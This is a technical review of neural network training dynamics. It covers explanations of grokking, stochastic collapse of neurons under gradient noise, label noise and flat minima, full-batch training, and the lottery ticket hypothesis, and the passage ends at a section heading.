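Symmetry explains the 70% test accuracy. The network adds the two numbers' input weights, so it always gives $a+b$ and $b+a$ the same answer. Because the training set contains three quarters of all pairs, about 72% of the test pairs appear in it in reverse order. The network got these right and failed on the rest.

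Symmetry also affected the order of memorisation. After about 1,000 steps, the network had learned the training pairs whose mirror images were also in the training set, but its accuracy on the other training pairs had fallen to zero, below random guessing. It learned those pairs later in the same stage.

By the end of memorisation, at about step 2,200, most neurons already had a leading frequency mixed with smaller amounts of others, which He et al. call a perturbed Fourier solution. Over the next stage, the leading frequencies kept growing while weight decay pruned the others, and the test loss dropped sharply. At around step 10,000, the training loss was so close to zero that weight decay became the main force changing the weights, which made the last stage slow.

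The role of weight decay is clearest in the last stage, when the norm falls, and harder to isolate in the middle stage. He and colleagues measured how concentrated a neuron's frequencies were by dividing the sum of the fourth powers of their strengths by the square of the sum of their squares. Two frequencies with strengths 3 and 1 give a ratio of 0.82. The ratio rises to 0.95 if either the weaker one halves or the stronger one doubles, so a rise can come from pruning the weaker frequencies, from further growth of the strongest one, or from both.

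### Grokking without weight decay

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose a different cause: the network starts with nearly fixed features and learns better ones only later. If the weights $w$ move only slightly from their starting values $w_0$, the output is approximately

$$f(w,x)\approx f(w_0,x)+\nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

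In lazy training, the gradient of the network's output at the start of training, $\nabla_w f(w_0,x)$, acts as a fixed set of features, and training only changes how the network combines them. In rich training, the features themselves change.

Kumar and colleagues controlled laziness by multiplying the network's output by a number $\alpha$. With a large $\alpha$, a tiny change in the weights can fit the data, so the features hardly move. Their main task was to predict a quadratic function of $D$ inputs. The starting features favour linear functions, and a lazy network needs on the order of $D^2$ examples to generalise, while a network that learns features needs on the order of $D$. For $D=100$, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 examples against 100. Between these amounts, a network can fit the training data lazily, do badly on new data, and then generalise once its features change.

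Networks trained with plain gradient descent and no weight decay still grokked while their weight norm *increased*. The same happened on modular addition with $p=23$. Making $\alpha$ smaller shortened the delay until it disappeared. It had the same effect on handwritten digits and on Nanda and colleagues' one-layer transformer, without any change to the starting weights.

Weight decay still plays a role in this account because it keeps changing the weights, which pushes a network out of lazy training. In the transformer, raising weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and then raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back.

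### A sharp transition from dense to sparse

Lyu and colleagues proved that the two explanations can operate in sequence. They considered networks whose weights start at a large scale $A$, under a small weight decay $\lambda$. At first the weights keep almost the same direction and shrink as $Ae^{-\lambda t}$. While they are large, a slight change of direction is enough to fit the data, so training is lazy. This stops working when $Ae^{-\lambda t}$ has fallen to about 1, at time

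$$t\approx\frac{\ln A}{\lambda}$$

With starting weights of scale $A=100$ and weight decay $\lambda=0.001$, the transition comes at a training time of about 4,600. Halving the weight decay delays it to about 9,200, while making the starting weights ten times larger delays it only to about 6,900. Soon after the transition, training moves towards a solution that fits the data with the smallest possible weight norm, or at least one that meets a necessary condition for this. The proof assumes smooth networks, gradient flow, an initial output of zero and very large starting weights.

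One example shows how weight decay can produce sparsity. The network computes $\sum_k(u_k^2-v_k^2)x_k$, so input $k$ has the effective weight $w_k=u_k^2-v_k^2$. For a given $w_k$, the penalty $u_k^2+v_k^2$ is smallest when either $u_k$ or $v_k$ is zero, and it then equals $|w_k|$. Weight decay therefore amounts to penalising the sum of the $|w_k|$, which tends to leave most effective weights at zero. The lazy phase instead keeps the sum of the $w_k^2$ small, which spreads the weight over many inputs. When only three of 100,000 inputs determined the answer, the network generalised only after it left the lazy phase.

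The later solution doesn't always generalise better. On data that suited the spread-out solution, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly 50%, which Lyu and colleagues call misgrokking. Like ungrokking, it shows that weight decay favours efficient solutions, and that whether those solutions generalise depends on the data.

### Which predictions separate the accounts

Each account predicts results that the other doesn't predict on its own, and experiments have confirmed some of both:

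| Result | Circuit efficiency | Lazy-to-rich transition |
|---|---|---|
| A grokked network reverts when its training set becomes too small | Predicted | Not predicted |
| The strength of weight decay doesn't affect how far it reverts | Predicted | Not predicted |
| Networks grok with no weight decay and growing weights | Not predicted | Predicted |
| Rescaling the output removes the delay | Not predicted | Predicted |

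Efficiency explains which circuit a network ends up using when weight decay penalises weight norm. Kumar and colleagues show that a network can grok while its weights grow, and they treat this as a counterexample, but their networks had no weight decay. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that grokking without weight decay makes their explanation incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent may itself have a similar bias. Lyu and colleagues found that their modular addition networks also eventually generalised without weight decay, though not abruptly.

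Kumar and colleagues also qualify their account, calling the transition out of lazy training "sufficient but not necessary" for grokking. The transformer they trained with AdamW soon departed from the lazy approximation but still grokked.

Theoretical work from 2025 mostly combines the two ideas. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a fast lazy phase followed by a slow drift towards the rich solution, which weight decay can trigger or speed up. *Position* (2025) attributes grokking to poor starting conditions, which smaller starting weights or larger targets can correct. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal link between weight norm and delayed generalisation as still unclear.

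A 2026 experiment by He and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of either account. The neurons' frequencies were already becoming distinct during memorisation, so the features were changing in that phase. Test loss fell most sharply while the weights were still growing, so a falling weight norm can't have caused that drop.

Efficiency probably better explains which solution remains at the end of training, while lazy training better explains how long the change takes. An experiment could test this by varying output scale and dataset size together, with weight decay on. Rescaling the output affects both circuits' scores equally, so if efficiency decides the outcome, rescaling should change the delay but not the critical dataset size.

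## How gradient noise removes and merges neurons

Weight decay and competition between pathways can each consolidate a network without gradient noise. Chen and colleagues argue that noise can too. In their theory, SGD can shrink a neuron's weights to zero or make two neurons identical, even when this keeps the training loss higher than it could be. They call this stochastic collapse. The mathematics is sound for a single weight. Neurons do merge in real image classifiers, but weight decay could explain part of that. Merging also leaves the network with more duplicate neurons.

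### Regions that SGD can't leave

An invariant set is a region of weight space that SGD never leaves once it is inside, whatever the learning rate, the batch size or the choice of examples. The gradients of a single neuron show why such regions exist. Take a neuron with incoming weights $w$ and outgoing weight $a$, and let $g_i$ be the rate at which the loss on example $i$ changes with the network's output. Then

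$$\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial a}=g_i\,\sigma(w\cdot x_i),\qquad \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial w}=g_i\,a\,\sigma'(w\cdot x_i)\,x_i$$

For most common activation functions, including ReLU and tanh, $\sigma(0)=0$. Then if all these weights are zero, both gradients are zero on every example, so no batch can move the neuron away from zero. But if only the outgoing weight is zero, the first gradient can still be non-zero and the neuron can start contributing again.

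Two neurons with the same incoming and outgoing weights get the same gradients from every example, so they stay identical. If they have the same incoming weights but outgoing weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the first neuron's incoming weights get gradients nine times as large as the second's, and the neurons drift apart unless the error is already zero.

Every hidden neuron has an invariant set of the first kind, and every pair of neurons in the same layer has one of the second kind. A layer of 512 neurons therefore has 512 ways to lose a neuron and 130,816 ways to merge two. Some networks have residual connections, which add an earlier layer's output to a later one's. For neurons with such a connection, the condition has to hold in both layers, so it is harder to meet.

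Full-batch gradient descent can't leave these sets either. Invariance explains why a collapsed neuron stays collapsed, but not why training would collapse it.

### Why shrinking noise pulls weights towards zero

Let $\theta$ be the distance between the current weights and an invariant set, such as the set where two neurons have identical weights. At $\theta=0$, every example's gradient is zero in the direction away from the set, so there is no gradient noise in that direction. Near the set, the gradients and the noise both grow roughly in proportion to $\theta$, so each update changes $\theta$ by a random percentage of its current value.

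Random percentage changes can shrink $\theta$ in a typical run even when the average change is a rise. Suppose $\theta$ either rises by 60% or falls by 50% at each step, with equal probability. The average change is a 5% rise, but one rise and one fall together multiply $\theta$ by $1.6\times0.5=0.8$. After ten of each, $\theta$ is at 11% of its starting value. The average over all possible runs of 20 steps is still 2.65 times the starting value, because a few runs grow enormously.

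The continuous version of this process is geometric Brownian motion:

$$d\theta=\mu\theta\,dt+\zeta\theta\,dW$$

Here $\mu$ is the average growth rate and $\zeta$ is the strength of the noise. Taking the logarithm turns percentage changes into sums. For a small change $x$, $\ln(1+x)\approx x-x^2/2$, and the average of $x^2$ over a short time $dt$ is $\zeta^2dt$. The logarithm therefore follows

$$d\ln\theta=\left(\mu-\frac{\zeta^2}{2}\right)dt+\zeta\,dW$$

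The noise adds a downward drift of $-\zeta^2/2$, so $\theta$ tends to zero whenever $\mu < \zeta^2/2$, even if $\mu$ is positive. Noise of the same strength at every value of $\theta$ wouldn't have this effect, because it would push $\theta$ away from zero as soon as $\theta$ got there.

### When noise outweighs the loss

For a single weight, let $D(\theta)=\frac{\eta}{2B}\Sigma(\theta)^2$, which is half the variance that the noise adds per unit of training time. Near zero, the slope of the loss is about $L''(0)\,\theta$ and the noise term is about $\frac12D''(0)\,\theta^2$. The weight then follows geometric Brownian motion with $\mu=-L''(0)$ and $\zeta^2=D''(0)$, so the invariant set attracts training if

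$$L''(0)+\tfrac12D''(0)>0$$

The first term is the curvature of the loss. If it is negative, the loss falls as the weight moves away from zero. The second term is the pull of the noise, which is proportional to $\eta/B$.

| Setting | $L''(0)$ | $D''(0)$ | $L''(0)+\frac12D''(0)$ | Does the set attract? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original learning rate | −0.02 | 0.06 | +0.01 | Yes |
| Half the learning rate | −0.02 | 0.03 | −0.005 | No |
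| Half the learning rate, weight decay 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.03 | +0.005 | Yes |

In the first row, noise holds the weight at zero even though moving it away would lower the loss. Halving the learning rate halves $D''(0)$, which is then too small to hold the weight there. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\theta^2$ to the loss and so adds $\lambda$ to its curvature, which is enough to reverse the result in the third row. Noise and weight decay are interchangeable in this formula, which makes them hard to tell apart in experiments.

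Chen and colleagues checked the condition on the loss $\frac14(\theta^2-\mu)^2$, which has two minima and a local maximum between them at $\theta=0$. With $\mu=1.5$, the theory predicts collapse once $\zeta$ exceeds $\sqrt3$, or about 1.73. In their simulations, runs with weak noise settled around the minima, while runs above the predicted threshold collapsed onto the local maximum.

The condition for a whole neuron compares signal with noise. Suppose a neuron has one input, one incoming weight, one outgoing weight and an activation function with slope 1 at zero. Training adds random errors of standard deviation $\nu$ to the answers. Zero then attracts the neuron if

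$$\frac{\eta\nu^2}{2}>\frac{\left|\sum_i x_iy_i\right|}{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the best-fitting straight line through the origin, so noise eliminates a neuron more easily when the relationship it has to learn is weak. In simulations with 1,000 runs at each noise level, the neuron began to vanish at about the predicted level.

### Many directions at once

A real neuron has many weights, and the distance to an invariant set then depends on all of them. Noise in directions at right angles to the shortest route back increases this distance. If the noise is equally strong in $k$ directions and proportional to the distance, the logarithm of the distance has a drift of

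$$\frac{(k-2)\,\zeta^2}{2}$$

For $k=1$ this is the familiar $-\zeta^2/2$. For $k=2$ it is zero, and for larger $k$ the noise drives the weights away. Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, also find that noise of this kind alone can trap a neuron only if there is just one direction to escape in. Otherwise the loss or weight decay has to pull the neuron in.

In practice, gradient noise isn't equally strong in every direction. If it mostly stretches or shrinks all the differences between two neurons together, it behaves like noise in one dimension and can still merge them. Chen and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for merging in many dimensions that covers this case, but they don't calculate whether a deep network meets it, so the evidence that deep networks collapse is experimental.

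### Merged neurons in image classifiers

Chen and colleagues trained two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. They used SGD with momentum, and replaced ReLU with GELU, a smooth relative of it, because ReLU has extra symmetries that complicate the analysis. To compare two neurons in the same layer, they measured

$$\frac{2\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert^2}{\lVert w_i\rVert^2+\lVert w_j\rVert^2}$$

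which is 0 for identical weights and about 2 for unrelated ones. After 100,000 steps, some layers of VGG-16 contained large clusters of nearly identical neurons. So did some layers of ResNet-18 after a million steps. Neurons with similar incoming weights also had similar outgoing weights, as the theory requires, while other layers showed little merging.

Chen and colleagues then counted the independent neurons in each layer by discarding those whose weight norm was below 10% of the layer's largest and counting each remaining cluster as one neuron. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons. In VGG-16, the fraction of independent neurons fell sharply between the seventh and eighth convolutional layers, where the width doubles from 256 to 512 channels. They take this as a sign that collapse counteracts the excess capacity.

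That result doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because all these networks were trained with a weight decay of 0.0005. SGD multiplies weight decay by the learning rate at every step, so a learning rate ten times higher applies ten times as much weight decay over the same number of steps. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2023) shows that a finite amount of weight decay can turn symmetric solutions, such as those with identical neurons, into local minima. A higher learning rate could therefore produce more merging through weight decay alone.

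Two other experiments kept the learning rate and the number of steps fixed, and so are better tests. In one, Chen and colleagues gave random wrong labels to a percentage of the images in each batch. More label noise left fewer independent neurons, as predicted, although wrong labels also make the task harder to fit. In the other, they varied the batch size at a learning rate of 0.02. Smaller batches should have the same effect as higher learning rates, but the number of independent neurons showed no clean trend. They suggest that sampling without replacement and random changes to the input images may be responsible. Until someone tests this, the experiments support a role for noise but not the simple $\eta/B$ rule.

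### Fewer parameters, more copies

Merging and vanishing have opposite effects on redundancy. A neuron that vanishes leaves the layer with one fewer working component, whereas 20 neurons that become identical all keep working. A single neuron with 20 times the outgoing weight could replace them, so the network has fewer independent parameters. But ablating any one of them removes only 5% of the group's contribution, so the layer would appear highly redundant.

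Merging therefore makes a network simpler without concentrating its computation in fewer neurons. The number of independent neurons falls whether neurons merge or computation becomes concentrated in fewer of them, so a drop in that number is poor evidence of consolidation on its own. For merging to lead to consolidation, someone would also have to prune the duplicates, or another process, such as weight decay in a deep network, would have to favour one copy over many.

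Gradient noise could delay specialisation. On the plateau in Saad and Solla's student networks, the hidden neurons are nearly identical, so the network is close to an invariant set. It leaves the plateau because small differences between the neurons grow. If noise shrinks those differences faster than the loss enlarges them, the neurons stay alike. Saad and Solla's calculation left out the accumulation of fluctuations from this noise, so it doesn't rule out such a delay.

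### Long training at a high learning rate

Practitioners often train at a high learning rate well after the loss has stopped falling, then lower it, and get a more accurate network. Stochastic collapse offers an explanation. Chen and colleagues worked it out for a linear student network with one hidden layer that learns from a linear teacher. As in the deep linear networks that Saxe and colleagues solved, the student learns each mode separately. With label noise, a mode of strength $s$ in the training data can survive only if

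$$s>\frac{\eta\nu^2}{2}$$

While the student's version of the mode is still small, it typically grows or shrinks as $e^{(2s-\eta\nu^2)t}$. If $\eta\nu^2=0.3$, a strong mode with $s=0.5$ grows at a rate of 0.7, while a weak one with $s=0.1$ shrinks at a rate of 0.1. After 100 units of training time, the weak mode has shrunk by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

Cutting the learning rate to a tenth lowers $\eta\nu^2$ to 0.03, and the weak mode then grows at a rate of 0.17. But it takes about 59 units of time to recover its original size, and each unit takes ten times as many steps as before. Doubling the length of the first phase would double the recovery time. The student can therefore finish training before the weak mode returns, which improves its predictions when the weak modes are mostly random errors in the training data.

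In the simulation, the networks had 64 inputs and 64 outputs, and the teacher had only eight modes, with strengths from 0.5 to 1. The student trained on 1,024 examples with noisy answers. After a short warm-up, it trained for 50,000 steps at a learning rate of 3.0, then for 10,000 steps at 0.3. Students trained with more gradient noise had lower test error on average over 256 runs. With ordinary batches instead of label noise, smaller batches also gave better results.

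The image classifiers behaved similarly. At a learning rate of 0.1, their training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by step 10,000. Chen and colleagues dropped the rate to 0.01 after 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps. Averaged over eight runs, networks with a later drop had fewer independent neurons at the time of the drop and higher final accuracy. But a longer first phase also means more weight decay, so these runs don't show that merging caused the gain in accuracy.

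The same calculation implies that some mergers are temporary. If noise has made two neurons nearly identical, they can separate again when the learning rate falls, as long as separating lowers the loss. The closer they are, the longer this takes. If weight decay holds neurons together, they can stay merged even without noise.

### Label noise and flatter minima

A wide network usually has many solutions with zero training loss, and label noise can make it drift among them after it has fitted the data. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) proved in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* that the network moves towards a stationary point of $L+\lambda R$, where $L$ is the training loss and $R$ penalises sharp minima (those where a small change in the weights raises the loss steeply). The coefficient $\lambda$ depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the strength of the label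 noise. Their result extends work by Blanc and colleagues (2020), which described the drift only close to a minimum.

Blanc and colleagues' version of the penalty is the sum of $\lVert\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\rVert^2$ over the training examples, which measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to its weights. For linear neurons with a single input, $f(x)=\sum_j a_jw_jx$ and

$$\lVert\nabla_\theta f(x)\rVert^2=x^2\sum_j\left(a_j^2+w_j^2\right)$$

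This is the squared weight norm multiplied by $x^2$. In this case, label noise favours the same solutions as weight decay, so it creates no pressure to remove exact duplicates either.

With many inputs, the same kind of penalty can favour sparse solutions. The simplest case is a diagonal linear network, which computes $\sum_k u_kv_kx_k$, giving each input its own pair of weights. A penalty on the squared weights then leaves most of the products $u_kv_k$ at zero, as in Lyu and colleagues' sparse example. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2021) reports an experiment in which label noise during the first 1,000 steps slowed convergence but led to a solution that generalised much better. Too much noise can prevent convergence.

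The shape of the noise matters as well as its strength. In *Shape Matters* (2020), similar networks started from large weights, which normally leads to solutions spread over many inputs. Training with label noise or small batches still reached the sparse solution, but plain gradient descent did badly, and adding noise of equal strength in every direction didn't help. This fits the idea that noise simplifies a network only if it fades near simpler solutions.

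Gradient noise can also erase an imbalance in a neuron's starting weights. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues found that a linear neuron's imbalance between outgoing and incoming weights stays constant without noise and helps determine whether the network specialises. In Chen and colleagues' linear student, noise makes the imbalance decay as $e^{-\eta\nu^2t}$. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) generalises this to other continuous symmetries. SGD approaches a balance point that doesn't depend on the starting weights, whereas the end point of gradient descent depends on them. Unequal starting weights may therefore matter less in noisy training, unless the network specialises before the imbalance fades.

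### Sparse features from large steps

In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) studied how a high learning rate and noise work together. They showed that, for a squared-error loss and batches of one example, SGD is equivalent to full-batch gradient descent with a particular kind of label noise, whose variance is proportional to the training loss. A network that fits its data quickly therefore loses most of this noise early.

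A high learning rate keeps the gradient noise strong. The weights overshoot and jump from one side of a valley in the loss to the other, so the loss stays roughly constant and the noise doesn't fade. This noise slowly shrinks features that the network doesn't need. In a diagonal linear network with 200 inputs, of which 20 mattered, a longer period of jumping gave a sparser solution.

Reaching the sparsest solution generally required both gradient noise and a high learning rate. With a small learning rate, the loss fell too fast for the noise to have much effect. With a high learning rate and full batches, which have no gradient noise, gradient descent generally didn't reach that solution, although it can in special cases, such as when the inputs don't average to zero.

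The researchers also trained DenseNets, a type of deep image classifier, without weight decay, so weight decay can't explain the results. They measured the average share of neurons active on an image, counting neurons with highly correlated activity as one. Near the end of the network, this share was typically 50–60% with small learning rates and 10–20% with large ones. The share kept falling until the learning rate dropped.

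But a drop in active features doesn't necessarily mean fewer neurons. In a small ReLU network, the simplification came from neurons becoming more selective, meaning they were inactive on more examples, and not from weights going to zero. The measure also counts a merged group of neurons as one feature, so it can't show whether the number of duplicate neurons fell or rose.

These effects depend on noise and step size in different ways:

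| Effect | Is noise necessary? | Is a large learning rate necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic collapse | Yes | Not in theory, if small batches or label noise make the noise strong enough |
| Flatter minima | No, a large learning rate can be enough | No, label noise can be enough |
| Sparse features in Andriushchenko and colleagues' networks | Yes, in general | Yes, to keep the noise strong |
| Merging through weight decay | No | No |

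*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes how full-batch gradient descent with large steps leads to flat solutions with balanced layers in linear networks. But flatness alone doesn't guarantee sparsity or good generalisation.

### Matching SGD without noise

If noise were essential to good solutions, full-batch training should do worse. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tested this by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images in every batch. Using the settings for SGD, the network did badly, but a series of changes closed the gap:

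| Training method | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD with batches of 128 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, similar settings | 75.42% |
| Ten times as many passes through the data, new learning-rate schedule | 87.36% |
| Plus a limit on the size of the gradient | 93.85% |
| Plus a gradient penalty and a higher learning rate | 95.68% |

These runs still altered the images at random. To remove that source of noise too, the researchers made ten altered versions of the dataset in advance and kept them fixed. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, against 95.20% for SGD on the same images. Adding noise to the full-batch gradient was much less effective. The better of two simple kinds of noise reached 79.25%.

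The gradient penalty divides the training set into fixed blocks and adds

$$\frac{\eta}{4}\times\text{average of }\lVert\nabla L_b\rVert^2$$

to the loss, where $L_b$ is the loss on block $b$. A short calculation suggests that this penalty can also replace the pull of noise in stochastic collapse. Near an invariant set in one dimension, write the gradient on block $b$ as $(L''(0)+\xi_b)\,\theta$, where $\xi_b$ averages zero and has variance $v$. If SGD used these blocks as its batches, the noise would have $D''(0)=\eta v$. The penalty is $\frac{\eta}{4}(L''(0)^2+v)\,\theta^2$, so it changes the curvature by

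$$\frac{\eta}{2}\left(L''(0)^2+v\right)=\tfrac12D''(0)+\frac{\eta}{2}L''(0)^2$$

This contains exactly the term $\frac12D''(0)$ that noise contributes to the condition for collapse. At the same learning rate and block size, full-batch training with the penalty should therefore be drawn to any one-dimensional set that attracts SGD. Either random batches or an explicit penalty can pull training toward the set because gradients differ less between examples near it.

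Geiping and colleagues compared accuracy, not the number of independent neurons, so their experiment doesn't show that the two methods simplify a network equally. It does show that networks can generalise this well without random batches. Noise remains a plausible cause of simplification in ordinary SGD, which has no such penalty.

### Adam and transformers

Most language models are trained with AdamW, so the theory for SGD doesn't carry over directly. As a neuron's weights approach zero, its gradients shrink, but Adam divides by a running estimate of their size, which shrinks too. The random steps then don't shrink in proportion to the neuron's distance from zero, so the pull towards zero probably weakens or disappears.

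Under Adam, gradient noise may be more likely to create duplicate neurons than to remove neurons. Two similar neurons can both have large gradients even when the difference between those gradients is small. Adam rescales both gradients by almost the same amount, so the neurons' updates still become more alike as the neurons do.

Ramachandran and Sra give sufficient conditions for trapping under Adam and AdamW, including when the noise is occasionally very large. They treat collapse as a series of separate mergers, which they detect by comparing many training runs. The size of the largest merged group varies most between runs when only some runs have completed a merger. For two groups of equal size, the variance of this size divided by its squared mean should peak at 1/8, when a third of the runs have completed the merger. In their theory, mergers can also reverse.

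Researchers have reported series of neuron mergers in small networks trained on tabular data and images, and in a transformer that learned modular arithmetic, though the statistical support varies. They also observed that weight decay drives mergers under AdamW. This extends the evidence beyond SGD, but modular arithmetic is very different from language, and the result again doesn't separate the effects of noise and weight decay.

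In an attention head, the corresponding simpler states are low-rank query and key matrices, which can distinguish fewer patterns. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, argue that either weight decay or strong gradient noise favours such states. They conjecture that regularisation forces neurons to merge when they are close enough, which would limit the number of distinct neurons in a layer however wide it is. In support, they found similar degrees of symmetry in the attention layers of two image transformers with about 80 million and 300 million parameters, though this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise either.

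Decaying the learning rate is one way to tell whether gradient noise or weight decay keeps neurons merged. In AdamW, the schedule usually scales weight decay and the gradient step together, so their relative strength changes little while the noise fades. If noise alone keeps two useful neurons alike, they should begin to separate late in training. If they stay merged as the learning rate approaches zero, either weight decay is holding them together or they haven't had time to separate.

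## Surplus width, lottery tickets and the moment the outcome is fixed

The lottery ticket hypothesis is about what a network contains before training starts, whereas competition, weight decay and gradient noise act during training. A wide network has an enormous number of subnetworks, and a few of them may happen to start with weights that suit the task. In small image classifiers, researchers can recover such subnetworks by going back to the starting weights. In larger classifiers, they usually have to use weights from slightly later in training. Early in training, even a tiny change can lead a network to a different solution.

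### Pruning back to the starting weights

Pruning can often remove 90% of a trained network's weights without making it less accurate. But a network that sparse usually does worse if it is trained from new random weights. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) found that the sparse network could often match the full one if they reset the surviving weights to their values before training and then trained it again. They call such a subnetwork a winning ticket.

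Their hypothesis is that every dense, randomly initialised network contains a winning ticket. To state this exactly, let $\theta_0$ be the starting weights and $m$ a mask, which has a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each weight to remove. The full network reaches its lowest loss on held-out examples at step $j$, with test accuracy $a$. The masked network reaches its own lowest loss at step $j'$, with accuracy $a'$. The hypothesis predicts that some mask satisfies

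$$j'\le j,\qquad a'\ge a,\qquad \lVert m\rVert_0\ll|\theta_0|$$

where $\lVert m\rVert_0$ is the number of weights kept and $|\theta_0|$ is the total number.

Researchers look for these masks with an algorithm called iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Draw random starting weights and set every mask entry to 1.
2. Train the network to the end.
3. Remove the smallest remaining weights (for example, the smallest 20%), ignoring their signs.
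4. Reset the surviving weights to their starting values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network is sparse enough.

For example, five weights might start at 0.3, −0.8, 0.1, 0.5 and −0.2 and end at 1.1, −0.9, 0.05, 0.4 and −1.3. The first round removes the third weight and resets the others to 0.3, −0.8, 0.5 and −0.2. The last weight survives because it ended large, even though it started small.

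Frankle and Carbin first tried this on LeNet, a network with 266,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits. A ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest held-out loss 38% sooner than the full network. A ticket with 3.6% of the weights matched the full network's performance.

They then kept the masks but drew new random weights. These networks began to lose accuracy when 21% of the weights were left, compared with 2.9% for the winning tickets. Both the starting values and the pattern of connections therefore matter.

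The weights' original starting values matter less while a network still has plenty of spare weights. VGG-19, an image classifier with 20 million weights, could lose up to 80% of them and still reach full accuracy when the rest were trained from new random values. With heavier pruning, networks given new values did much worse than winning tickets, the pruned networks that restart from their original values.

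### Does training find the tickets?

These experiments show that a subnetwork *can* learn the task alone, but not that it accounts for most of what the full network learns during training. Frankle and Carbin separately conjecture, but do not test, that SGD "seeks out and trains a subset of well-initialized weights". On this view, wide networks are easier to train because they contain more candidate subnetworks.

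*exploring the lottery ticket hypothesis*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests a stronger version, in which some random circuits already help to reduce the loss at the start of training and SGD reinforces them. As the parts of a circuit develop, each makes the others more useful, so the circuit can improve suddenly.

The pruning experiments can't settle this, because a subnetwork that could do the whole job alone might share the work with others in the full network. The algorithm also chooses the ticket by looking at the end of training, so the experiments show only that a subnetwork picked in hindsight can learn the task alone.

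Frankle and Carbin found that the tickets' weights moved further during training than the other weights, which rules out the simplest explanation, that they start close to their final values. Part of this difference may come from the method, since pruning keeps weights that end large and many of those started small.

Ding and colleagues' work on modular addition provides better evidence of selection, because strengthening a frequency at the start made it more likely to survive. Merrill and colleagues' parity networks fit the conjecture less well, at least if a good start means larger weights, because the neurons that came to dominate didn't have noticeably larger weights until late in training.

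### Good subnetworks in untrained networks

The existence claim also has theoretical support, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. In a stronger version of Frankle and Carbin's claim, a wide enough random network should already contain a strong lottery ticket, which is a subnetwork that performs well without any training of its weights.

We can explain this with a counting argument. Suppose a good small network needs a connection of strength 0.3 between two points. A wide random network can provide many parallel routes between them, each with a random strength. The strengths of these routes add up, so we can change the total by removing some of them.

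With 20 routes whose strengths are spread evenly between −1 and 1, there are just over a million ways to choose which to keep. In about 450 of them, on average, the strengths of the kept routes add up to within 0.001 of 0.3. Each extra route doubles the number of choices, so halving the error takes about one more route. Repeating this for every connection gives a close copy of the small network. A full proof must also handle the nonlinear functions and limit how errors build up from layer to layer.

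This argument doesn't explain what training selects. The same random network contains far more subnetworks that compute wrong answers than right ones, and finding the right mask still requires information about the task.

*Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* (Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2023) describes edge-popup, a method for finding a subnetwork. Edge-popup gives every weight a score and uses only the weights with the highest scores. It adjusts the scores by gradient descent while the weights stay fixed. The method still learns from data, although it changes only the mask, which determines which weights are used.

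### Width as repeated draws

Width could also help by giving a network more chances to start with a useful neuron. If each neuron independently starts well placed with probability $q$, the chance that at least one of $m$ neurons does is

$$1-(1-q)^m$$

For $q=0.01$, this gives:

| Neurons | Chance of at least one good start | Average number of good starts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1 |
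| 500 | 99.3% | 5 |

With 500 neurons, the chance of at least two good starts is 96%. A network wide enough to almost certainly have one useful neuron will therefore usually have several. This is another way surplus width can produce redundancy early in training.

*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) studies this on sparse parity, the task that Merrill and colleagues used. The answer is the product of $k$ relevant inputs hidden among $n$. In the paper's theoretical analysis, each neuron starts with connections to only $s$ randomly chosen inputs. A neuron is lucky if its $s$ inputs include all $k$ relevant ones. A lucky neuron has fewer irrelevant inputs to rule out, so it needs roughly $s^{k-1}$ examples instead of $n^{k-1}$.

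For 50 inputs, four of them relevant, the trade-off looks like this:

| Starting inputs per neuron | Chance that a neuron is lucky | Neurons for a 99% chance of a lucky one | $s^{k-1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09% | about 5,050 | 1,000 |
| 25 | 5.5% | 82 | 15,625 |
| 50 | 100% | 1 | 125,000 |

The last column shows only how the number of examples scales and omits the full theorem's other factors. A wider network can use neurons that are rarely lucky but need little data when they are.

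Edelman and colleagues also prove a limit on this trade-off. A network can make up for a lack of width with more data or more training steps, or by succeeding less often. But the combination of these resources it needs to learn every possible parity grows with the number of possible sets of relevant inputs. If four of 50 inputs are relevant, there are 230,300 such sets.

About 200,000 training runs tested the trade-off, with 10 to 100,000 hidden neurons and 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often, needed fewer examples and learned in fewer steps. This was also true with ordinary starting weights, which connect every neuron to all the inputs. Sparse starting connections helped further, and two per neuron worked best. More data sometimes made success less likely, but not in wider networks.

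The results fit the idea of repeated draws, although we can't tell from success rates alone which neurons were responsible. The researchers also found that width usually helped on 16 real tabular classification tasks, but they describe those tests as preliminary.

### Why training isn't a blind search

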